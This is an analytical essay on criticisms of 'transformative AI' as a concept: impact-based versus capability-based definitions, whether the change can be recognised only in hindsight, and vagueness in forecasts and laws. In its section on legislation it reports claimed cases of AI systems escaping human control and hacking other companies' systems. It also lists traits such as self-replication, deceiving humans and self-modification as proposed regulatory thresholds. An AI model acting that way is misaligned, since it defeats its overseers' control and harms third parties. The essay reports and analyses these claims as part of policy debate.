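# Criticisms of transformative AI as a concept: vagueness, hindsight and hype

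## What "transformative AI" means and why it was defined by impact

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as farming or factories did. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, set out the term in May 2016 to explain which kind of AI the organisation cared about. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, still uses the term. One of its funds is called Navigating Transformative AI, and a deputy director wrote *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI* (2026) for readers new to the subject. Economists also use the term. In their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek write of what may be the most consequential economic change since the Industrial Revolution.

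Critics object to the concept itself, apart from any dispute over whether or when such AI will come. They argue that people can recognize a change of this size only after it has happened, which makes the term a poor guide to action beforehand. They also argue that the term is too loose to forecast with and that it groups together futures with little in common. Finally, they argue that it is insiders' language that makes claims about AI sound larger or firmer than the evidence allows.

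All of these complaints start from the term's unusual impact-based definition, which picks out a system by its effects on the world. Most names for advanced AI have a capability-based definition, which picks out a system by what it can do, whether or not anybody uses it. Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), for example, vary but generally describe a machine that matches humans across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The online forum LessWrong draws the same contrast in its entry on transformative AI. If a laboratory built a machine that could do every desk job on Earth and never switched it on, the machine would be AGI but not transformative AI, because it would have changed nothing.

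### Karnofsky's two definitions

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave a rough definition and then a detailed one. The rough one describes transformative AI as AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than)" either the agricultural or the industrial revolution. He chose these revolutions because he believed each had permanently changed the nature of civilization. He also thought it a mistake to dismiss another such transition as unprecedented, since two had happened in roughly 10,000 years, one of them in the last 300.

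He granted that the comparison leaves a great deal to judgment, and the detailed definition was his attempt to narrow it. An AI system or technology counts if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

- AI able to do everything human scientists would need to do, without human help, to develop some other technology, where that technology eventually gets wide credit as the main driver of a transition on the scale of the two revolutions.
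- AI able to do, without help and at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its total wages.
- Technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

Karnofsky wrote "unaided" to clearly distinguish the systems he had in mind from those that existed in 2016. He was not predicting that AI would do science alone, and he thought people and machines might well work faster together. The date in the jobs description keeps the threshold from shifting every time people leave automated work for something new.

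Karnofsky called the detailed definition "far from precise" and said that neither definition strictly implies the other. For example, if machines could do most of the world's jobs at the same cost as human workers, but law or habit kept them out of workplaces, they would meet the detailed definition without having caused a transition. Or suppose AI tools made human physicists several times faster, the physicists built cheap fusion power, and cheap power remade the world economy. AI would arguably have precipitated the transition, but it would not meet the detailed definition, because no system could have done the physicists' work alone, none could have done most jobs, and a fusion plant is not an AI-centred technology.

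Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would "quite likely" meet the rough one too. He used the detailed definition for his comparisons and predictions, and he hoped it would help people judge for themselves later whether transformative AI had arrived.

### Why a funder wanted an impact-based definition

Open Philanthropy had to rank causes. It judged a cause's importance by how many people the problem affected and how deeply. It also practised what it called hits-based giving, which means accepting many failed grants for the sake of a few enormous successes, so it looked for the most extreme outcome a cause could produce, even an unlikely one. In US policy, it had found possible reforms worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. For changes on a still larger scale, Karnofsky proposed a different test, which was to list the most significant developments in history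 and ask whether anything in the cause could compare. He expected the answer to be "no" for most causes but thought it might be "yes" for AI. The rough definition of transformative AI more or less describes AI that would pass this test.

The wording also let the funder avoid arguments about machine minds. An AI system could count as transformative without human-like consciousness or emotions, and without many human abilities. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, described the same motive in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021). Cotra said people would ask what happens if the AI has no feelings or can't love, and whether it will be one unified program or something more spread out, like the industrial revolution. The funder wanted to point to the thing that could go extremely well or extremely badly while staying "intentionally agnostic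 about everything else".

Karnofsky compared transformative AI with AGI, with superintelligence (an intellect far beyond humans in virtually every domain) and with high-level machine intelligence (AI that does most human professions at least as well as a typical person). He expected anything that fit one of these terms to also fit his description of transformative AI in terms of jobs. In a footnote, preserved in an older copy on Open Philanthropy's website, he allowed one exception for a system that had the abilities but cost more than human workers. He thought this gap was minor because computing tends to get cheaper quickly.

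The reverse does not hold. AI might speed up research enormously by reading the scientific literature, forming hypotheses and designing experiments, while remaining poor at much else. It might accelerate a single important science. It might also greatly improve surveillance, although Karnofsky said that whether this counted would depend on how things played out. He wanted the concept to include such cases for two reasons. Their risks and benefits could differ from those of superintelligence and still deserve attention. His forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years also relied on there being many paths to it, some of which would not require copying most of what a human brain does.

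Researchers outside the funder found this last reason persuasive. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) argued that terms like AGI and human-level AI direct concern towards human-like or very general systems, when less general systems could also have very large effects on society. They therefore recommended "transformative AI", while calling its breadth a limitation as well as a strength.

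Whether impact was a good basis for the definition depends on what the definition is for. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions for 69 terms, distinguishes between people who want to build AI, people who want to study its effects on society, and people who want to regulate it. Builders get more from definitions based on a system's form or the path to it, while definitions based on impact or risk are more useful for studying the consequences. A grant-maker asking where the largest consequences lie belongs mostly in the second group, so an impact-based definition makes sense for that purpose. It may not suit someone who has to set a date or write a rule.

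An impact-based definition has another advantage, which became clearer later. When the size of the change is part of a term's meaning, it is harder to stretch the term to cover something milder. Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with an interview podcast, that "AGI" used to mean something very extreme, but that venture capitalists now tend to use it for something much milder, on the level of GPT-5. People then see that little has changed and conclude that AGI was never a big deal.

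### Ability and effect in one concept

However, Karnofsky's detailed definition is only partly based on impact. Its descriptions about scientists and jobs both concern what AI systems are "capable of". The machine in the basement, which the rough definition excludes, would fit the description about jobs if it were cheap enough to run, since the work it could do may well account for most of the world's wages.

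The scientist description involves both a capability and an effect. The AI need only be able to do the research, but the technology being researched has to be one that people eventually credit with driving a transition. That transition is an effect of the other technology rather than of the AI itself. Only the description that covers surveillance and weapons requires AI technology itself to have changed the world.

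This means that two readers of the same post could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether transformative AI exists. One, using the jobs description, could say it arrived the day a laboratory finished its tests, while the other, using the rough definition, could say that no transformation has happened yet and perhaps none will. Karnofsky meant his "quite likely" to close this gap. He thought AI that could do most paid work at the same cost as human workers would probably be enough for a major economic transformation, and would probably far surpass people in some fields. That may be right, but it is a prediction about prices, laws and how widely people, firms and institutions will use the technology. The detailed definition is a guide to the rough one only if that prediction holds.

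### Later wordings

Others soon changed the wording, and each change shifted the balance between what AI can do and what effect it has. An expert survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), defined the term as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing humans in at least 50% of economically useful work. This required AI to have taken over the work, whereas in 2016 it only had to be able to do it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) credits Karnofsky with a definition in which the transition also happens much faster than the historical ones, a condition that appears in neither of his 2016 definitions.

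Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the funder's definition misunderstood it, underestimating the change Open Philanthropy had in mind. He thought this was understandable because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" was widespread, sounded similar and usually referred to a much smaller change. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures across recorded history: life expectancy, GDP per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, energy use per person, war-making capacity (a stand-in for overall technological power) and the share of people living in democracies.

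The charts show that the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars had small effects compared with the change that followed industrialization. The longer study behind them, Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, used estimates that put world GDP per person between about 90 and 200 dollars (at 1990 prices) from ancient times until 1800, and at 6,539 dollars in 2000. Average life expectancy may have changed by about 5 years over the whole pre-industrial era, and it then rose by about 36. The charts leave out happiness and the strength of social ties because Muehlhauser found no usable long-run data on them. He added that AI might make a change of this size inevitable well before most of it took place. The comparison also shows how loosely the original post defined transformative AI. One of Karnofsky's examples in 2016 was AI that sped up science as much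 as the Scientific Revolution had, which on Muehlhauser's measures would fall far short of the impact of the Industrial Revolution.

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Karnofsky described transformative AI more simply, as "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future", and added the emergence of humans to his list of past examples. Most of the piece is about a more specific idea he called PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement), meaning one or more AI systems that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He argued that the supply of human minds limits innovation. If AI could do everything those minds do for research, including making more and better AI, new ideas would produce more researchers, who would produce more ideas. PASTA is defined by capability, and transformation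 is the expected result. Karnofsky also hoped the term would clear some baggage from the AGI debate, because something narrower than AGI could be enough.

*Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), part of Cotra's forecasting work for the funder, is the only source that defines the threshold as a rate of growth. The draft did not yet represent the institution's view. It defines transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable. The factor of ten comes from the industrial revolution, which took growth from roughly 0.1% a year to roughly 1%. The world economy now grows at 2 to 3% a year, so the software would have to raise growth to 20 or 30%. At 30%, the economy would double about every two and a half years, compared with about every 25 years today.

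The assumption about use matters because developers might build systems with this power and then put them to other uses. Cotra explained this in an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, and said the forecast was for when such systems would exist. The growth definition therefore measures a system's ability by the effect it could have, and the machine in the basement could meet it.

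This definition was still too abstract to model directly. When Filan suggested that it might not be concrete enough because it didn't describe the software, Cotra agreed that this was a drawback and said that the funder's staff used more specific pictures internally. The forecast was based on a single trained model, general enough that many copies of it, deployed everywhere, would set off the transition. Cotra estimated when somebody could afford the computing power to train that model, and called this a proxy. The estimate could be too late, because a collection of specialized systems might transform the economy before any single model could. It could also be too early, because the necessary data and training environments might still be missing when the computing power became affordable.

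## Whether such a change can be recognized, and regulated, before it is over

If AI counts as transformative only once it has set off a change as large as farming or factories, people may have to wait for the change before they can use the word. The hindsight objection turns this delay into a case against the concept:

1. An AI system is transformative only if it precipitates a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.
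2. People can tell that a transition has reached that scale only after most of it has happened.
3. So people can tell that a system is transformative only after most of the transition has happened.
4. Funders and governments need a concept they can apply beforehand, while they can still influence the outcome.
5. So transformative AI is the wrong concept for them.

Step 1 fits Karnofsky's rough definition but not his description of AI able to do most paid work, because that ability could be tested before any transition. Step 2 is a claim about history. Step 4 assumes that people can't act on a concept until they have established that something falls under it, which is doubtful, since people buy fire insurance before there is a fire.

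### What people noticed during the two revolutions

Farming fits step 2 well. People in the Fertile Crescent, the arc of land between the eastern Mediterranean and the Persian Gulf, were growing wild cereals by about 11,500 years ago, but villages that lived mainly off domesticated crops and herds became common only about two thousand years later. The gap was longer in Mexico and Central America. People there had domesticated squash by about 10,000 years ago and maize by about 9,000. Chemical traces in skeletons from Belize suggest that maize became a staple only about 4,000 years ago, so the people who planted the first squash could not have known what farming would lead to.

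Nobody knows what early farmers noticed of the agricultural revolution as it happened. Muehlhauser left it out of his comparison of historical events for Open Philanthropy because most of it came before recorded history. Early farmers had no writing or statistics, so their experience is a poor guide to what a modern society could detect.

The industrial revolution is a better test. Historians usually date its start to about 1760. A French diplomat used the phrase in a letter in 1799, and Friedrich Engels used it in 1845, adding that people were only then beginning to recognize the revolution's historical importance. The phrase became standard in English after Arnold Toynbee's lectures were published in 1884. Economic growth was also slow. According to the newsletter AI Snake Oil, it averaged below 3% a year and was remarkable because it continued for decades. In Britain, where the revolution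 began, output per person probably grew by less than 1% a year until about 1830, so slowly that a war or a few bad harvests could hide the growth from anyone looking at a single decade.

Even so, people at the time noticed much of the change. English textile workers were smashing machines by 1811. In 1814 the statistician Patrick Colquhoun marvelled at how far British manufacturing had advanced in thirty years. David Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to his *Principles of Political Economy* in 1821, conceding that machines could hurt workers, and Thomas Carlyle called his time the Age of Machinery in 1829. Parliament passed a weak first law on conditions in cotton mills in 1802 and a stronger one in 1833, half a century before Toynbee's lectures appeared.

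None of these people could have predicted the next two centuries of growth. Step 2 is therefore right that people could not know the full size of the change until it was over, but wrong if it means that they could tell nothing useful before then.

### Descriptions that have to wait

The philosopher Arthur Danto explained why some true descriptions of an event are unavailable when it happens. "The Thirty Years' War began in 1618" is true, but nobody could have known it in 1618, because its truth depends on how long the war lasted. Danto called sentences that describe an event by referring to a later one "narrative sentences". He imagined a chronicler who knows everything as it happens and writes it all down. This chronicler could record that Protestant nobles in Prague threw imperial officials out of a window, but not that they had started a thirty years' war.

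"This system precipitated a transition comparable to the industrial revolution" is a narrative sentence, which means its truth depends on later events. The strongest part of the hindsight objection is that a laboratory could know everything about its own system and still lack the facts about those events, which better tests would not supply.

It is also limited, because the chronicler would have known in 1618 that there was a revolt and that armies were gathering. People could flee without knowing what the war would later be called. Someone might even have guessed correctly that the fighting would last for decades.

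Predicting a transition, noticing one under way and confirming that it reached a certain size are different tasks. Prediction requires evidence that the transition is likely. Noticing it requires signs that things are changing, even if it is unclear how far they will go. Only confirming its size has to wait for the outcome. Danto's point applies to this last task, so a critic who wants to show that the concept is useless beforehand needs another argument.

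### "AGI is not a milestone"

In May 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote AI Snake Oil, argued that AGI is not a milestone. They meant that if a company announced that it had built AGI, businesses and governments would have no reason to act differently. The argument applies at least as strongly to transformative AI, which is defined by its impact.

Narayanan and Kapoor began by contrasting AGI with the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. A nuclear explosion left no doubt that the project had reached its goal, and the bomb had immediate consequences. They expected AGI to have neither a clear moment of success nor immediate consequences. OpenAI defined AGI in 2018 as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Narayanan and Kapoor thought this definition could be very useful to people who care about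 effects, but said that it describes the state of the world rather than a property of an AI system. Whether AI outperforms people at their jobs depends at least as much on products, training, the organization of firms and the law as on the AI. They therefore called it a "category error" to try to settle the question by testing a system alone in a laboratory.

Their example was a medical researcher, whose job no AI system can do, however capable it is, if society refuses to let AI systems run large experiments on people. They also argued that until AI has spread everywhere, nobody will know whether a system could automate real work even in theory, because no simulation captures enough of the real world's complexity.

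This argument goes further than the appeal to history, because it would apply to a fast transition as well as a slow one and casts doubt on prediction as well as certification. Its claim about properties is right, and defenders of transformative AI can accept it, since an impact-based definition already implies that an unused machine has transformed nothing.

The claim about testing is too strong. Laboratory tests can show that an AI system lacks something it would need to transform the economy, even if they can't show that its use will do so. A system that fails at routine office work under easy conditions, for example, is not about to take over most of the world's jobs. Similarly, a drug trial can't establish how many lives a medicine will save, because that depends on its price and on whether patients take it, but it can rule out medicines that do nothing.

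The nuclear comparison also needs qualification. The first test explosion, in July 1945, showed that the device worked, but the effect of nuclear weapons on world politics took years to become clear. The contrast with AI still holds for recognizing the capability itself, because a bomb either explodes or doesn't, while general ability in AI has no such clear threshold.

Remarks by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in September 2026 fit their account. When the company released its model GPT-6 Astra, he told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that future observers might look back on Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, took the suggestion as a historical claim, like saying that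 an early smartphone began the smartphone era. In Danto's terms, Brockman put forward a narrative sentence before anyone could check it.

Australian specialists disputed OpenAI's claim that the AGI era had begun in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). The claim also set off no legal or contractual process. Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, although it had under an earlier agreement with Microsoft. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, noted that the American review of the model was voluntary and that Europe had no check before release. The episode is good evidence that a company can declare AGI without settling anything, but weaker evidence that experts would also be divided over a system with much larger effects.

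### Acting before the outcome is known

One reply to the hindsight objection is that the important date is when the outcome is settled, which may be long before anyone can confirm it. Muehlhauser suggested in a footnote that the eventual impact of the industrial revolution "may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810", although most of it was still to come. He used the date to illustrate Open Philanthropy's view that AI had a decent chance of locking in effects on that scale within a few decades.

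The date of 1810 is a debatable judgment made in hindsight. By then steam engines and cotton mills were established in Britain but had barely spread beyond it, and Europe was at war. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably doubt that any such date exists. They wrote that if steam power had been enough, the Roman Empire would have had an industrial revolution. They think the long-run effects of AI depend on choices that people will keep making long after it is invented.

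If lock-in does happen, though, it makes recognition harder and early action more valuable. Somebody who waited until the 1840s for proof would have missed the period when the outcome was still open. Step 4 of the objection assumes that acting requires certainty. The footnote gives a reason to doubt that assumption, but it doesn't show that anyone can spot a transformation early.

In reply, Karnofsky granted that no measure of the "transformativeness" of AI rises steadily from year to year, and that transformative AI might not feel as if it were on its way until shortly before it arrived. He proposed watching underlying trends instead. In January 2020 there were few recorded cases of COVID-19 and no general sense of emergency, but cases were growing exponentially, and some people worked out that hospitals could fill and schools could close. He also gave the example of water heated from 70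 to 150 degrees Fahrenheit, which shows no bubbles, though anyone who knows that water boils at 212 can predict that it will boil if the heating continues.

These cases show that people can foresee a drastic change before anything drastic has happened. But both forecasts rely on knowledge of earlier cases. People know the boiling point of water because they have boiled it many times, and epidemiologists had seen other epidemics. Nobody has watched AI transform an economy, so forecasters can measure its progress without knowing how much progress would bring a transformation. Karnofsky recognized this difficulty, noting that computers played chess better than any human long before they could reliably tell dogs from cats, and that AI researchers disagreed radically about which results were impressive. He favoured measurable trends, such as the size and cost of models, but someone still has to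 argue that these trends are linked to a transformation.

Another way to avoid relying on hindsight is to define transformative AI by what it would do. Cotra's version covers software that would greatly speed up growth if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Software could meet this definition before anyone used it, just as a pharmacist can label a dose of poison lethal before it kills anyone.

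The pharmacist can do so because other people and animals have taken the poison. The first AI system of its kind would have no such record, so Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about simulation are most persuasive here. The condition also leaves open how far the law would let people use the system and how much firms would reorganize around it. Two economists who agreed about the software could disagree on these points and reach opposite conclusions. Still, if a system took over most of the work in a few firms, and then in a whole industry, observers would learn more at each step about what wider use would do.

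People can also look for signs that a change is under way. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted early warning systems for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, and conceded that it might bring sudden changes. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) described an estimate of this kind, published in November 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. The estimate concerns AI research and not the wider economy, so it can't confirm a transformation, but it is the sort of evidence people would want while one was under way.

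### Writing the law in time

A law needs a clearer definition than a funder does, because it has to specify what is prohibited. The lawyer Katalina Hernandez (2025), in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, raised the hindsight objection against proposals to ban AGI that define it roughly as whatever AI could lead to human extinction. She argued that a ban defined by outcome cannot take effect until the damage is done, and that after extinction nobody would be left to enforce it.

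Strictly speaking, this timing problem applies only to a ban on AI that *causes* extinction. A ban on AI that *could* cause it would apply earlier, but a court would have to decide how likely extinction was, and companies could dispute every estimate.

Hernandez recommended banning the features that make the outcome possible. She took nuclear arms control as her model, which sets thresholds such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Inspectors can check these limits without predicting a war. Her examples for AI, meant only as illustrations, were the ability to replicate without human help, to acquire resources on a large scale or to deceive people systematically. She warned that if specialists did not work out the details, policymakers would regulate whatever was easiest to measure, probably the amount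 of computing used in training, and companies would stay just under the limit.

Lawmakers already use numerical thresholds as stand-ins to help identify the companies they have in mind. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compares the computing thresholds in the European Union's AI Act with the threshold of 45 million monthly users that another EU law uses to single out online platforms.

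A numerical limit on AI models can be too strict or too loose. An advocate of a ban, commenting on Hernandez's posting of *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, proposed forbidding the training of any model that has more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, or is likely to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The advocate admitted that superintelligence might need a hundred times that scale, or that better methods might eventually make it possible to train one on a desktop computer. OpenAI's GPT-4 had already scored slightly above 86% in 2023, so the test-score limit would have banned a model that millions of people went on to use without any transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution.

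*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, gives examples of how such stand-ins have failed. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbade placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, which the treaty's wording did not cover. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, by contrast, was too broad. Read literally, its ban on unauthorized access made criminals of people who shared a password with a partner or looked at social media at work.

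The same article also defends imperfect rules. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but it is easier to follow and enforce than an order to drive safely. A stand-in for transformative AI could likewise be useful without matching the concept exactly, depending on how many harmless systems it caught and how many dangerous ones it missed.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, shows how hard it is to recognize and regulate such a change before it is over. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence by what a system can do. The definition covers AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, AI that somebody could easily modify to do so, and AI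 that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Since matching humans is enough, it includes much of what people usually call AGI. Under the bill, individuals who violated the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

The bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. One listed trait is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Others include deceiving humans, modifying the system's own functions and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A regulator could look for these traits before any catastrophe, as Hernandez wanted.

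*Reason* objected that the terms of the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act describe AI that already exists. The bill's sponsors said in their press release that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their account the bill would outlaw systems that leading laboratories have already built. Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also thought the proposal went too far, although he had urged the Senate in 2023 to create an AI agency and thought a temporary pause might be necessary.

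Whether it is a mistake for the bill to cover today's AI depends on what its sponsors wanted. Their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), cited recent cases in which AI from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. Lawmakers who consider current models dangerous may well mean to stop them. But if current models already have a trait and superintelligence has not arrived, a regulator can't use that trait alone to judge how close superintelligence is. The trait may still be a good reason to regulate current models for the harm they can do now.

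Defenders of the term "transformative AI" can answer that these objections don't count against it, because Open Philanthropy defined it to describe an area of grantmaking, not for use in statutes. This is a fair defense of Open Philanthropy, which can fund research on a 10% chance of such a change and lose only money if nothing happens. But a prosecutor enforcing a law that used the term would have to prove that a particular defendant's system met the definition.

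Legal definitions can still refer to an AI system's immediate effects. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, an American bill first introduced in 2019, covers automated systems based on their role in important decisions about people. Cavello and colleagues note that this approach needed no update when ChatGPT appeared, whereas drafters had to revise definitions based on capability. A regulator can check whether software helps decide who gets a loan, but can't yet tell whether it has started a new industrial revolution. An effect that distant fits better in a law's statement of purpose. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends including such a statement and frequently reviewing whether the law's measurable limits still serve that purpose.

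## Whether the term is too vague to forecast and covers too many scenarios

A resolvable forecast is worded so that people who disagree now will later agree on whether the predicted event happened. Critics say that forecasts of transformative AI, such as a 50% chance by 2060, fail this test because "comparable to the industrial revolution" has no agreed measure. A related complaint is that the term leaves unclear which future to expect, since explosive growth, mass unemployment and permanent dictatorship could all qualify.

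### The computer age as a counterexample

In his 2021 posts on forecasting, Karnofsky gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. A reader commented on one of the posts that nobody could resolve such forecasts. The reader thought very many things might count as a "qualitatively different future", and that the comparison with the industrial revolution was only slightly better.

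The reader's counterexample was the computer age. The world economy almost tripled between 1760 and 1840, growing about 1.4% a year, but it grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, or about 4.3% a year. The Soviet Union also collapsed and China rose during the second period. Software was a major part of the growth, so existing software may already have brought about a transition of the required size.

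The counterexample works if "comparable" refers to total growth over 80 years, but not if it refers to a break in the growth rate. On the estimates behind Cotra's definition, the industrial revolution made growth about ten times as fast, whereas the step from 1.4% to 4.3% is only a threefold rise, and growth has since slowed to 2 or 3%. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone favour something like the second reading. They quote the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who called the industrial revolution "a phase transition in economic history", and they count the long growth that followed as part of it. On that view, the thirtyfold expansion would be a later stage of the industrial revolution rather than a separate change comparable to it.

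The reader's own figures also make it hard to credit software with the growth. By 1965, when few firms owned a computer, the world economy had already more than tripled from its 1940 level, growing by an average of at least 4.5% a year. That leaves an average of at most about 4.3% a year for the next 55 years, when software spread almost everywhere. Growth did not speed up as software spread, though it might have slowed more without it.

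A break in the growth rate therefore seems the better reading. But Karnofsky doesn't specify this, and the reader is still right that two informed people could look at the same 80 years and disagree about whether a large enough transition had happened.

Karnofsky conceded that the term was quite vague and that he would not hand it as it was to superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. He defended using it because he had found no better way to point at something important, and he thought most people would get the idea. The reader doubted this and asked why a definition unfit for superforecasters was suitable for forecasting a single year. The reader argued that if it wasn't suitable, Karnofsky should have warned people when he gave his percentages.

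The term's vagueness may do little harm to the forecasts themselves. If the economy of 2036 looks much like today's, or if machines run nearly all of it, people will agree on whether transformative AI has arrived. The wording matters in the cases between these. Vagueness does more harm to comparisons between forecasts, because when two people name different years, it is hard to tell whether they disagree about AI or about what the term means.

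### What a growth threshold leaves out

Cotra tried to be more precise by defining the term through economic growth, as a tenfold acceleration from about 3% to 30% a year. The change would be obvious, because an economy growing at 30% would be almost fourteen times as large after a decade, rather than about a third larger.

The reader who raised the computer age also had two objections to this definition. The first was that if growth rose tenfold while software's share of the economy stayed the same, it would be unclear whether software had caused the acceleration. The second, more serious objection was that the definition excludes slow but drastic futures. If growth fell to 1% a year for 150 years, the economy would end up only about four and a half times its present size, but AI could still shift society's values or lock in a political order in that time. Many people who worry about AI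 worry about such a future, which would fall far short of the threshold.

Karnofsky pointed out that a footnote in Cotra's report allows AI to count as transformative without producing the GDP growth the report describes. This exception makes the definition fit the concern better, but it means people must again judge what counts as transformative, which the growth figure was supposed to make unnecessary.

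GDP can also be a poor measure of the change. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* describes a hypothetical economy where measured GDP grows by only 1.5% a year despite full automation. A separate, more familiar problem is that statistics undercount the benefits of new products. Agrawal and colleagues, for example, summarize work by Coyle and Poquiz, who found that GDP misses free digital goods and improvements in personalized services. Growth of 30% would therefore be excellent evidence of a transformation, but a transformation could also happen without it.

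PASTA, Karnofsky's more specific idea, also leaves open how much faster science would become, as the reader noted. Computers already do most of the calculations and simulations that earlier scientists would have considered their work, and the step from 90% to 99% automation could take years at ordinary growth rates. Karnofsky answered that some degree of automation would make progress dramatically faster than ever before, though he agreed that his posts had not proved this.

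### Different sizes and kinds of change

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compared four definitions of transformative AI and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. Karnofsky's definition and one by Zhang and Dafoe both refer to the industrial revolution. Another, by Dafoe alone, refers to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" with no criterion for "radical". Horowitz's covers AI that goes beyond a narrow task but "falls short of achieving superintelligence", so it conflicts with Karnofsky's, which would include a superintelligence that remade the world.

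Their remedy was to separate three levels. All three involve practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo with the knowledge and resources available. The levels differ in how broad and how extreme the change is:

- **Narrowly transformative AI** could change one domain for good, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
- **Transformative AI** could change most important aspects of life, as electricity did.
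- **Radically transformative AI** could also sharply alter measures of human progress and well-being, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

The scheme deals well with differences in size, and "as big as electricity" is a much clearer claim than "transformative". But it also gives the term "transformative AI" a new meaning. What Karnofsky calls transformative AI is *radically* transformative AI in the scheme, and what the scheme calls transformative AI would not meet his definition. The levels are also based on an AI technology's *potential* for impact, because nobody can be certain of the impact in advance. This lets people use the labels early, but they can then argue about the technology's potential instead of its impact.

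The levels also don't separate different kinds of change. A world in which AI cures most diseases and one in which it keeps a dictator in power forever could both belong at the top level, but preparing for them would mean funding different work. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone acknowledged a related difficulty with surveillance, which they placed at the narrow level although it might have far wider effects if it led to robust authoritarianism.

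In a short online post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo traced this sort of problem to defining things by outcome instead of process. He granted that outcome definitions make it clearer what people are talking about, but thought they made it harder to understand how and why the outcome might come about. He said researchers know roughly what the key variables are for AGI, whereas transformative AI could refer to all sorts of things, and whether something counted could depend on politics, economics and society.

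One reader asked whether an outcome might be better than a made-up story about a process that nobody fully understands. Another saw no need to choose between them, since knowing the outcome you want helps you search for a process that leads to it. Both replies seem right about how to pick a subject, but Ngo's argument is stronger for forecasting. Cotra, for example, had to assume a single trained model before estimating a date. Forecasters who assume different processes can give different dates for the same outcome, so they need to state the process too.

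### Shares of work and rates of productivity

Other researchers have tried to set the threshold with a number. The 2019 expert survey required AI to replace humans in at least half of economically useful work. That is easier to check than a comparison with the industrial revolution, but the survey's definition, unlike Karnofsky's jobs description, doesn't specify which year's work counts. The year matters because the set of human tasks changes as machines take them over, as Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) pointed out in *The Economics of Transformative AI*. Machines have probably already automated more than 80% of the tasks people did in 1800, yet people still have jobs.

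The economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, define the term as AI that raises growth in total factor productivity to at least 3 to 5 times its historical average, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports. Total factor productivity compares output with the capital and labour used to produce it, as the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) explains. If the average is about 1% a year, roughly the US figure, the threshold is 3 to 5%. That would be extraordinary by modern standards but far below the 30% economic growth in Cotra's definition. Forecasters using this definition would also have to agree on whose historical average to use and how many years the faster growth must last.

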